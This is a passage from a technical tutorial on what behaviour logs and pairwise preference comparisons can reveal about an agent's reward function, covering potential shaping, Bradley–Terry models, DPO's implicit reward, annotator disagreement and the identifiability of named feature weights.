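Rewards in avoided states are not completely free, because a high enough reward would draw the agent in. Suppose an unchecked delivery now leads to a complaint desk, where the courier can apologise or drive off. A courier that always requests inspections never sees this desk. If an auditor assumes that apologising earns 100, the unchecked route becomes worth at least 0.9 × 100 = 90 more. To keep that route below 1.8, the reward for the unchecked delivery itself must be lower than −88.2. With that adjustment,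 the log fits equally well whether the courier likes or dislikes apologising.

The situations an agent avoids are often the ones that matter most to an auditor. If the agent never reaches a position to do harm, its log doesn't show what it would choose there. Unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational agent would eventually include such situations, but a log of ordinary length may not.

### What each kind of record determines

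Skalse and colleagues prove exactly how much of the reward function each data source determines. Their results for behaviour assume unlimited data, a finite number of states and actions, and known transition probabilities and discount factor.

| What the auditor has | What remains open | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Q-values | Successor redistribution | The average reward of each action in each state |
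| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy, with β known | Potential shaping and successor redistribution | How much better one action is than another in the same state |
| Trajectories sampled from such a policy | The same, plus any change to the rewards of unreachable steps | The same, in the states the agent can reach |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any optimality-preserving transformation, including rescaling | Which actions are best in each state |
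| Trajectories sampled from such an optimal policy | The same, plus nearly all rewards in states the agent never visits | Which actions are best in the states it visits |

The result for Boltzmann-rational policies has a short proof. Suppose two rewards, R₁ and R₂, lead to the same policy with the same β. In each state, the log-odds between two actions equal β times the difference in their Q-values, so the policy fixes all of these differences. The Q-values under the two rewards can therefore differ only by a number that depends on the state, which means that Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s) for some Φ. Shaping R₁ with this Φ produces a reward with exactly the same Q-values as R₂. The Q-values in turn fix the average reward of each action, because

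E[R(s, a, S′)] = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(S′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Whatever difference remains between R₂ and the shaped version of R₁ must average out to zero for every action, and that is successor redistribution. For maximum-causal-entropy policies the argument is the same, with a softened maximum.

The Boltzmann rows leave out rescaling only because the auditor is assumed to know β. If β = 1, doubling all the courier's rewards would raise the inspection rate from 69% to 83%, so the auditor could use the log to rule out the doubled rewards. Few auditors know β. Without it, they can determine the "how much better" in the table only up to an unknown positive factor.

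The table also implies that an agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that never does. The Boltzmann model links how often the agent makes a mistake to how much reward the mistake loses, so an auditor can work out the loss by counting mistakes. This works only if the agent's mistakes follow the formula. If the courier skips inspections because its scanner jams on 31% of jobs, the gap of 0.8 reflects how often the scanner jams rather than the courier's reward.

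### Continuous environments and other ways of discounting

A courier's position and speed vary continuously, so a theory limited to finitely many states leaves out many real agents. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces. It considers agents that earn a bonus for randomness, act for a fixed number of steps, and have rewards that depend only on the state and action. Two rewards give these agents the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes on sets of steps that the agent visits with probability zero. Successor redistribution doesn't arise because the rewards don't depend on the next state. The ambiguity therefore remains even when the states aren't discrete.

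They also prove that the equivalence class always contains a reward that simply restates the agent's behaviour. In terms of the inverse temperature β, it is

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s)

For the courier with β = 1, this gives ln 0.69 ≈ −0.37 for requesting an inspection, ln 0.31 ≈ −1.17 for an unchecked delivery, and ln 1 = 0 for delivering the inspected parcel, the only action available at that point. An agent with this reward never has to look ahead, because every state has a future value of zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call such rewards myopic. A courier that ignores the future and gets more reward for requesting an inspection than for an unchecked delivery would produce the same log as one that accepts a delay in order to deliver an inspected parcel, so an auditor can't tell from the log whether the courier is planning.

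The results so far also assume exponential discounting, where a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Behavioural scientists often find that hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive constant k, fits people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefits one step after that. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so buying looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better.

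Such an agent's behaviour depends on how it handles its own change of mind. A naïve agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never buys, while a resolute agent buys and then exercises as planned. Skalse and Abate define noisy, Boltzmann-style versions of all three for tasks that are certain to end. They prove that the behaviour of naïve and sophisticated agents determines the reward up to a modified potential shaping, which again shifts the value of every action in a state by the same number. The formula with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) no longer works, so the analyst has to compute the new rewards backwards from the end of the task. They leave open exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour in resolute agents.

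The paper's other main result limits what an auditor can conclude about patience. In nearly all environments of this kind, if two ways of discounting treat the first step of delay differently, then for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour under one of them and different behaviour under the other. For example, the courier's original and shaped rewards produce the same behaviour at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.4, the inspected route is worth 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 under the original reward, less than the 1 for an unchecked delivery, but 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3 under the shaped reward. If the courier became less patient in this way, it would start skipping most inspections under the original reward and request more of them under the shaped one. An auditor can't tell from a log collected at γ = 0.9 which of the two rewards the courier has.

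### What survives

Here are four rewards for the courier that all fit an inspection rate of 69% with β = 1:

| Reward function | Deliver unchecked | Request inspection | Deliver inspected | Return of the inspected route | Gap between the routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Potential of 3 on "inspected" | 1 | 2.7 | −1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Potentials of −4 and −4.44 | 5 | 0 | 6.44 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
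| Myopic | −1.17 | −0.37 | 0 | −0.37 | 0.8 |

Only the last column, the difference in value between two actions in the same state, is constant, because shaping shifts both values equally and successor redistribution shifts neither. Reinforcement learning researchers usually record such differences as advantages, which measure how far an action's value is above or below the value of following the policy from that state. If β is known, an auditor can report every optimal advantage in every state the agent can reach.

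Skalse and Abate, in their earlier work on partial identifiability, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive rescaling. The courier's log therefore also determines how its reward ranks other policies in the same environment, including ones the courier has never followed. Under all four rewards in the table, inspecting every parcel has an expected return 0.4 higher than inspecting half of them. An optimal agent's log shows only which policies are best, not the order of the rest.

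Reward functions that produce the same behaviour can rank states differently. Under the original reward, the best achievable return is 2 in the "inspected" state and 1.8 at the start, so the courier seems better off once it has an inspected parcel. Adding a potential of 3 on "inspected" changes the first figure to −1 and leaves the second at 1.8. An auditor can't tell which state the courier would rather be in unless the record includes a choice between the two.

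An auditor can compare the immediate rewards of two actions in the same state if both lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, because potential shaping then changes both average rewards by the same amount. Suppose the courier can also abandon an inspected parcel, which ends the job, as delivering does, but with a reward of 0.5 instead of 2. The difference is 1.5. With a potential of 3 on "inspected", the rewards become −1 for delivering and −2.5 for abandoning, and the difference is still 1.5. From a log that includes this choice, an auditor can't tell whether the courier's weight on inspected deliveries is positive, but can tell that delivering an inspected parcel is worth 1.5 more to the courier than abandoning it.

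## What do pairwise comparisons reveal about a reward?

Instead of watching an agent act, an auditor can work from comparisons, such as the ones developers use to fit reward models. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, and picks a winner y_w over a loser y_l. Under the Bradley–Terry model, developers look for the reward function r that makes the average of

log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

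as large as possible over all the recorded choices. Only the difference between two responses to the same prompt matters here. If c(x) is any function of the prompt, adding it to the reward changes nothing:

[r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

The comparisons therefore leave one free number for every prompt.

### Scores for different prompts

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 7 and 5 to two answers about tax, and 4 and 1 to two answers about cooking. It predicts that annotators will prefer the better tax answer 88% of the time, since σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and the better cooking answer 95% of the time. Subtracting 5 from both tax scores makes them 2 and 0 and leaves these predictions unchanged, but the better cooking answer, at 4, now outscores the better tax answer.

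An auditor therefore can't test the claim that the tax answer that scored 7 is better than the cooking answer that scored 4. The auditor also can't test a rule that blocks every response scoring below 3, because it would allow both tax answers in the first version and block both in the second. The auditor can say that the gap between the cooking answers (3) is larger than the gap between the tax answers (2), provided the annotators are equally consistent on both topics.

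This shift is potential shaping in an episode that lasts one step. The prompt x is the starting state, and the response is the only action. Since the final state has potential 0, shaping adds γ × 0 − Φ(x) = −Φ(x) to the reward, which depends only on the prompt.

### Which items share a scale?

Pairwise comparisons form a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that someone has compared. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain that an analyst can rank all the items only if this graph is connected, meaning that a path of comparisons links every item to every other. If the log-odds of A over B are 1 and the log-odds of B over C are 0.5, then A is 1.5 above C, even if nobody has compared A with C. But if annotators compare only A with B and C with D, the graph has two unconnected parts. Raising A and B by the same amount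 leaves the predicted comparisons within each pair unchanged, so the data don't show whether A is better than C. Comparisons of B with C would connect the two parts.

Preference data for language models usually compares only responses to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt have their own free constant. Leaderboards compare the models themselves across many prompts, which can link every model to all the others. If all the models are linked, their scores share a single free constant, which analysts usually fix by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one model's score to zero.

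An auditor could try to compare rewards across prompts by asking annotators whether an answer about tax is better than an answer about cooking. With enough of these comparisons, only a single constant for the whole dataset would be left undetermined. But it's not clear what the annotators' judgments would mean, since an annotator might prefer the tax answer because they care more about tax.

Connectivity is also a matter of degree. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure it by looking for two candidate reward functions that nearly agree on the pairs in the training data but disagree about the responses on which the model will be tested. If such a pair exists, connectivity is low. (The measure ignores prompt-only shifts.) They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them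 all on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions and responses:

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average gap between scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets focus on safety, so they contain few comparisons like those in the test. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and the best-connected one didn't give the best accuracy. Still, an auditor who relies on a reward model outside its training topics should check which comparisons link those topics to the new ones.

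### The implicit reward of direct preference optimisation

Developers can also train a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give its derivation. The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the best policy when training penalises moving away from a reference model π_ref, with λ in place of τ:

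π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

The first term is called the implicit reward. The second term involves a sum over every possible response, which is too long to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. DPO therefore adjusts π until the first term alone accounts for the annotators' choices.

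The same formula works for the courier robot, whose developers trained it with λ = 1 and raised its inspection rate from 10% to about 20%. Its implicit reward is ln(0.198/0.1) ≈ 0.68 for requesting an inspection and ln(0.802/0.9) ≈ −0.12 for delivering unchecked. The returns used in training were 1.8 and 1. Each is higher than the implicit reward by about 1.12, the log Z term, so the gap between the two actions is 0.8 under both rewards. An auditor who looked only at the finished robot got a gap of −1.4, but one who also knows the reference policy can recover the training reward's preference for inspections.

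This works only with the right reference. If the auditor wrongly assumes that the robot started out inspecting half its parcels, the formula again gives −1.4, which has the wrong sign. The auditor also needs λ to know the size of the gap, and must assume that training reached the best policy. Raheja and Pochhi add that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses that were very unlikely under the reference model. For example, if training raises the probability of a response from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its implicit reward is 4.6λ, although the model still almost never gives it.

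### Which token earned the reward?

Language models produce a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An analyst can treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. But the annotators compare complete responses, so their choices constrain only the total reward of each response, and potential shaping can move credit between the tokens.

Suppose a delivery company's chatbot opens with either "Sorry" or "Hello" and then gives the same delivery time. From the annotators' choices, an auditor infers that the response with "Sorry" is worth 1 more. Here are two ways to divide the credit:

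- "Sorry" earns 1, "Hello" earns 0, and the delivery time earns 1 after either opening.
- Both openings earn 0, and the delivery time earns 2 after "Sorry" and 1 after "Hello".

Both versions give totals of 2 and 1. With no discounting, shaping the first version with a potential of −1 on the state after "Sorry" produces the second. The claim that the annotators' reward favours the word "Sorry" itself holds only in the first version, so it depends on a convention about where to assign credit.

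In DPO, the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, so an auditor could colour each token by its share. This would show where training changed the model's predictions. But treating the shares as per-token rewards means assuming that every state has a future value of zero, as in the courier's myopic reward, and the comparisons don't support that choice over any other.

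Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of every length, including single steps and the empty fragment, whose return is 0, determine the whole reward function except on steps that can't happen. For the courier, an annotator would compare "requests an inspection" with "delivers unchecked". These are worth 0 and 1 under the original reward, and 2.7 and 1 under the shaped reward, so the annotator's choices would distinguish two rewards that the courier's behaviour cannot. The theorem applies only if the annotator judges just the reward within each fragment, which someone who prefers the inspection request because a good delivery will follow is not doing.

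### Why mistakes are informative

Skalse and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of comparison. They assume unlimited data and, for the noisy comparisons, a Bradley–Terry annotator with a known β. The table omits steps that never appear in a comparison, because the comparisons can't determine their rewards.

| What the annotator compares | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with noise | Nothing else |
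| Complete trajectories, with noise | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Fragments, without noise | Positive rescaling and, in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Complete trajectories, without noise | At least the same shaping, and positive rescaling |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories, without noise | The same shaping, and positive rescaling |

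In the second row, the potential must be the same in every starting state because the theorem covers comparisons between trajectories that start in different states. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, their comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

As with an agent, how often an annotator makes mistakes shows the size of the gap between two options' values. Suppose the annotator values an inspected delivery at 1.8, an unchecked one at 1 and leaving the parcel at the depot at 0.6. Without noise, values of 100, 1 and 0.6 would fit the choices just as well. With Bradley–Terry noise and β = 1, the annotator chooses the inspected delivery over the unchecked one 69% of the time, and the unchecked delivery over the depot 60% of the time. We can calculate the gaps of 0.8 and 0.4 from these rates.

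Lotteries give some of this information without noise. The annotator could choose between a guaranteed unchecked delivery and a gamble that leads to an inspected delivery with probability p and to the depot otherwise. An annotator who maximises expected value would switch to the gamble at p = 1/3, which shows that the value of unchecked delivery lies a third of the way from that of the depot to that of inspected delivery.

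The error rates are useful only if the noise model is right. If an annotator prefers A to B 75% of the time and C to D 99% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives gaps of 1.1 and 4.6, so the second is 4.2 times the first. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, an older alternative with normally distributed noise, gives gaps of 0.67 and 2.33, a ratio of 3.4. Both models fit the two rates perfectly. The second gap is larger under either model, but the ratio depends on which model the auditor chose.

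The theorems also assume that annotators judge each pair many times, which is a practical difficulty because a single choice shows only the direction of a preference, not its strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers strength from other signals, such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Because some annotators are faster than others, the method compares response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by one annotator. In simulations, it needed 61–83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy. It replaces the assumption about error rates with a weaker one, that faster answers within a group mean stronger preferences.

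### When no Bradley–Terry reward exists

So far we have assumed that some reward function generated the choices. Pukdee and colleagues drop this assumption and find that the data still contain the conditional preference distribution, which gives the probability that y beats y′ for each prompt and each pair that annotators compare. The data always determine these probabilities, even if no reward function reproduces them.

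A Bradley-Terry reward that fits the comparisons exists exactly when, for every pair that annotators compare, the odds of y beating y′ equal h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for some positive function h. The reward is then log h. This condition always holds if the winning and losing responses come from two independent sources, such as a strong model that writes all the winners and a weak one that writes all the losers. Pukdee and colleagues warn that it may fail if someone makes each winner by editing the loser.

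The odds condition is demanding. Fang and colleagues point out that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but a Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 free scores to explain them. With three items, the log-odds of the best beating the worst must equal the sum of the log-odds for the two neighbouring pairs. This fails if an annotator knows which option is better but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Each neighbouring pair then implies a gap of 2.2, so the best item should score 4.4 above the worst and win 99% of the time, but it wins only 90%. An auditor who has all three comparisons will notice that the model is wrong. With two responses per prompt, there is only one probability and one gap, so the model fits each prompt perfectly whatever the annotators do. Auditors therefore need at least three responses per prompt to test the model prompt by prompt.

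Scores fail more clearly when preferences form a cycle. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each comparison. No scores can reproduce these preferences, but a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to them will still get scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

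The scores can therefore depend on how often the developer collected each pair. If all three pairs are equally common, A, B and C get equal scores. If A and B are compared ten times as often as the other pairs, A scores 0.71 above B, with C halfway between them. If C and A are compared ten times as often, C scores 0.71 above A, and A drops from first place to last. The annotators' preferences are the same in all three cases, so an auditor who reports from the second case that "annotators value A most" is describing an effect of the sampling plan.

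With more data, the fitted reward stabilises whether or not the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on two synthetic datasets that had the same best-fitting reward, but only one dataset had a true Bradley–Terry reward. With 131,072 comparisons, both models came close to the best-fitting reward. The average error in predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the dataset with a true reward and 6.6 for the other. An auditor should therefore compare predicted preference rates with observed ones, since stable scores are no evidence that the model is right.

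### Annotators who disagree

Preference data usually come from many people, and developers often pool their choices without recording who made which. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that anonymous comparisons of two responses can't reveal the mixture of preferences in a population, even with infinitely many annotators who each make one choice. (Raheja and Pochhi credit this result to "Qin et al.", but it comes from this paper.)

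A short example proves this. Every annotator has a reward θ·φ, but the weights are θ for half of them and −θ for the other half. For any pair of responses, if the first group prefers one with probability p, the second prefers it with probability 1 − p, so the pooled rate is always 50%. Weights of 5θ and −5θ would produce the same data, and so would annotators who don't care at all. The claim that "annotators are indifferent to politeness" therefore fails the test, because the data would be the same if half of them loved politeness and the other half hated it just as much.

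Pairwise comparisons can fail to reveal even which response has the higher average reward. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B by 2, and 40% prefer B to A by 8. The average reward favours B by 2, but A wins 53% of the comparisons. A would also win 53% if everyone preferred it by 0.11. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no one can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, as two earlier groups of researchers had also observed. DPO instead follows the Borda count, which ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives. The fitted reward therefore describes which responses tend to win, and may barely reflect a minority's strong preference.

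Despite the impossibility result, an auditor can sometimes recover a mixture, but has to assume the number of types. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if the population consists of exactly two Bradley–Terry types and the data cover all pairs of at least five items, the pairwise probabilities almost always determine both types and their shares. The exceptions, which include equal groups with opposite preferences, have measure zero, meaning that scores and shares drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of producing one. Nearly opposite groups would probably still take a great deal of data to separate.

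Chidambaram and colleagues propose a simpler remedy: letting each annotator choose the best of three responses. Suppose the responses are very polite, neutral and rude, with politeness scores of 1, 0 and −1, and half the annotators put a weight of 2 on politeness while the other half put −2. Together they would choose the neutral response only 12% of the time, whereas indifferent annotators would choose it a third of the time. Fox and colleagues proved the general result in econometrics in 2012. Their theorem requires that the features vary enough, that annotators' weights are unrelated to the responses they see, and that extreme weights are not too common.

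Chidambaram and colleagues simulated two opposite personalities and a third unrelated one, then trained a separate model for each type they inferred. With two options per question, the best model predicted the opposite personalities' choices 52% and 55% of the time, little better than chance. With three options, the figure was 58% for both. Models trained with the true types reached 76% and 77%, so the types were still hard to find even when there was enough information in principle.

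Collecting many comparisons from each annotator also works, but more features require more comparisons, and a reward model may have thousands of features.

A 50% split may mean that annotators disagree, that they are choosing at random, or that they find the responses equally good and pick one only because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate these explanations, but that two changes to the questionnaire can. Adding an "abstain" option shows how many annotators have no preference. Asking the same annotator twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting. In an evenly split population with fixed opinions, two different annotators disagree half the time, but each annotator gives the same answer both times. If everyone chooses at random, the same annotator's two answers also differ half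 the time. Asking twice assumes that the two answers are independent apart from the annotator's lasting preference, so it would mislead an auditor if people remembered their first answer and repeated it.

The same problem can arise when a language model makes the comparisons. If its preference weights change with the wording of the question or the persona in the prompt, pooling its choices is like pooling the choices of different people. A weight near zero could then mean that the model ignores a feature, or that it favours the feature in some contexts and avoids it in others. An auditor can distinguish these cases by recording the context of each comparison and analysing each context separately.

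## When do the data fix the weights on named features?

Audits usually report weights on a few named features, so they rely on the form R = θ·φ. This makes it easier to check what a set of comparisons determines. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the log-odds of preferring response A to response B are

θ·φ(A) − θ·φ(B) = θ·Δ, where Δ = φ(A) − φ(B)

An auditor can learn only the number θ·Δ from annotators' choices on this pair, however many times they judge it. Each pair therefore gives the auditor one linear equation in the weights. Two sets of weights, θ and θ′, fit all the comparisons equally well exactly when (θ − θ′)·Δ = 0 for every pair in the data.

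Given the noise model, the comparisons determine every weight exactly when the observed differences Δ span all directions, meaning that an auditor could build any change in the features by scaling and adding observed differences. This is the rank condition. With ten features, it requires at least ten pairs. Liu and colleagues note that if the condition fails, the comparisons still determine the directions of θ that affect reward differences. An auditor can test a combination of weights, c·θ, exactly when c is a sum of multiples of observed differences.

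### Features that rise together

Suppose that in every pair of replies from a delivery company's chatbot, one reply is a point politer and a sentence longer than the other. With politeness listed first, every difference is Δ = (1, 1). Annotators choose the politer, longer reply 88% of the time, so the two weights add up to 2. Here are three ways to divide that total:

| Weights on politeness and length | Politer, longer reply wins | Politer, shorter reply wins |
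|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

The data determine the sum of the weights but not how it is split between them. The weights (5, −3) also fit the data, so an auditor can't tell whether annotators like or dislike length. Assuming that neither weight is negative would narrow each one to between 0 and 2. The split matters because the three sets of weights give different results for a polite, short reply (last column), which a developer might want the chatbot to write.

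Adding pairs of replies that have the same length but differ in politeness would settle the question. If the politer reply wins 73% of the time, politeness has a weight of 1, and so does length.

Features in real data are rarely perfectly correlated, so the rank condition usually holds. But if politeness and length have a correlation of 0.99, the auditor needs roughly 50 times as many comparisons to estimate each weight as precisely as with uncorrelated features.

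### Features that never differ

A feature that has the same value in both responses adds nothing to Δ, so the comparison gives no information about its weight. If annotators only compare replies to the same customer, their choices cannot reveal a weight on "the customer is asking for a refund", however many comparisons they make. Their choices can still reveal whether politeness matters more in refund cases, because politeness differs between the replies.

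*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) defines a dataset's measurable preferences as the features that differ between the responses in a pair. It finds that these features depend heavily on how developers generate the responses. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they discuss environmental issues. An auditor can check which features differ before paying anyone to compare responses.

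Categorical features can fail the rank condition even when they vary. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied AI shopping agents that chose from a page with four columns of products. Every product is in exactly one column, so adding the same number to all four column weights changes no choice. The researchers therefore set the fourth column's weight to 0. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this gives the first three columns weights of −0.26, −0.74 and 0.16. If they had set the second column's weight to 0 instead, the first column's weight would have been +0.48. An auditor can tell that the first column's weight is 0.48 higher than the second's, but not whether it is positive or negative.

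### A short feature list can settle sequential behaviour

When an agent acts over several steps, a short feature list can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. In the setting that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study, only one set of weights fits the behaviour for a given β if no non-zero combination of the listed features amounts to potential shaping on the steps the agent takes.

They also show that the undetermined directions do not depend on the agent's true weights. An auditor who knows the environment can therefore check a feature list for these directions before observing the agent.

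The courier robot shows what such a list achieves. With all three of its features listed, the 69% inspection rate leaves two weights free. Dropping the inspection request still leaves one free, since weights of 1 and 2 on the two kinds of delivery fit as well as 5 and 6.44. A list with only one feature leaves nothing free:

| The only feature on the list | Its weight | What an audit might conclude |
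|---|---|---|
| Inspected delivery | 0.89 | The courier likes delivering inspected parcels |
| Inspection request | 0.8 | The courier likes requesting inspections |
| Unchecked delivery | −0.8 | The courier dislikes delivering unchecked parcels |

All three lists of features fit the log perfectly, and for each list only one weight fits. The log therefore fixes the weight only if we assume that nothing outside the list matters to the courier, so the audit should state that assumption as part of the claim.

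Observing more behaviour can rule out a short list of features. Suppose the courier can also abandon an inspected parcel for no reward. The first list predicts that it will deliver the parcel 71% of the time, while the other two predict 50%. If the courier delivers 71% of these parcels, those two lists are wrong, but a longer list that includes inspected deliveries could still fit.

An auditor can also get a unique answer by using a selection rule, such as Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rules. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares criterion in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. They say that it chooses a representative of the compatible rewards and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

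### Weights depend on units

Suppose a courier has a weight of −3 on each damaged parcel and −1 on each hour of delay. An audit might report that safety weighs three times as much as speed. If the auditor measures delay in minutes instead, the weight on delay becomes −1/60, and safety weighs 180 times as much as speed, even though the courier hasn't changed. In general, dividing a feature by k and multiplying its weight by k leaves every reward the same.

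An exchange rate between stated amounts doesn't depend on the choice of units. This courier would accept up to three hours of delay, or 180 minutes, to save one parcel from damage. The sign of a weight also stays the same when the units change, provided that the new scale increases in the same direction as the old one.

Researchers often try to avoid choosing units by standardising features, dividing each one by its standard deviation in the data. Each weight then describes the effect of a typical variation in that dataset. Suppose annotators in two studies put the same weight of 1 on each point of politeness. If the standard deviation is 2 points in one study and 0.5 in the other, the standardised weights are 2 and 0.5, and the second group seems to care a quarter as much about politeness.

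*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) standardises both the features and the reward, and states that this makes coefficients comparable across training environments. These coefficients can be used to compare how much of the reward's variation goes with typical variation in a feature. They don't show whether a given amount of harm earns the same reward in two environments, because the standard deviations of harm and reward may differ between them.

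The coordinates of a language model's internal representation have no natural units or directions. Suppose a reward model computes 3u + v from two coordinates. An engineer could rebuild the network to use p = u + v and q = u − v, and the same reward would be 2p + q. If the network used p = 3u + v and q = v, the weights would be 1 and 0. All three networks give every response the same score, so the weight on a single coordinate is little evidence of what the reward model rewards.

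*IR³* (2026) aims to make such a model readable with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Because the reward model's last layer is linear, the score splits into one contribution per feature, equal to the feature's weight times its activation. Making a feature's activations ten times smaller and its weight ten times larger would leave the contribution unchanged, so an auditor should report contributions to particular scores instead of weights. These contributions still depend on the dictionary, because another dictionary could split the same score among different features.

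### Features left off the list

A weight can also absorb the effect of something missing from the list. Suppose annotators don't care about politeness but value each extra sentence at 0.5, and replies have on average two more sentences for each extra point of politeness. An auditor who lists only politeness will find a weight of roughly

0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1

The first term is the true weight on politeness, and the second is the weight on length multiplied by how much length rises with politeness. This formula is exact for linear regression but approximate for logistic regression, where leaving out a feature also tends to shrink the other weights because the omitted feature's effect looks like noise.

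The rank condition does not detect this error. Politeness varies, so the data determine its weight within the auditor's model, and more comparisons only make the wrong estimate more precise. Passing the condition therefore supports the estimated weights only if the list includes everything that matters to the agent and varies with the listed features.

Some methods label features without adjusting for other features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) calls a feature positive if its activation correlates with human preferences. One of its positive features relates to privacy, respect and responsible communication, according to GPT-4o's descriptions. People may value these qualities or something else about the responses that contain them.

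An auditor can check for missing features by adding suspected ones and refitting the weights. In two of the three environments in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adding text features such as hedging to a judge's harmfulness score raised the share of reward variance explained by about 0.19, so the score alone had missed something that predicted reward. But the better fit doesn't show that the weight on harmfulness was wrong, because features unrelated to harmfulness can also improve the fit. To check that weight, the auditor needs to compare it before and after adding the features.

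Experiments provide stronger evidence. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested whether AI shopping agents respond to prices themselves or to something that goes with them, such as quality. When the researchers matched both ratings and prices, the price effect largely disappeared, which suggests that the agents had been responding to price.

Matching only the ratings made the agents much more sensitive to price. The researchers suggest that agents follow a hierarchy of rules, in which a strong cue such as ratings partly displaces price. This is possible, but their main results are in percentage points, and effects measured that way can change even when the weights don't. Suppose being cheaper adds 1 to an option's log-odds and being more expensive subtracts 1. Between equally rated products, an agent chooses the cheaper one 73% of the time and the more expensive one 27%,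 a gap of 46 points. If a better rating adds 3 to the log-odds, the agent chooses the better-rated product 98% of the time when it is cheaper and 88% when it is more expensive, a gap of only 10 points.

### Named features in human preference data

Movva and colleagues searched seven preference datasets for features that explain annotators' choices. They turned each response into a numerical representation, took the difference within each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It learned 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active in a typical pair. Larger dictionaries gave more redundant features and barely improved predictions. A language model described each feature from five pairs, and they kept only descriptions that let another model recognise the feature in new pairs.

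They then estimated the effect of each feature in a separate logistic regression, controlling only for the difference in word count. Here are some of the changes in win rate they found:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions | −14 points |
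| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

These figures pass the test as descriptions of the record. For example, refusals on LMArena win less often than other responses of similar length. But most of the figures don't pass as weights on what annotators value, because each regression leaves out the other 31 features and anything the autoencoder missed. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that the features cause the choices.

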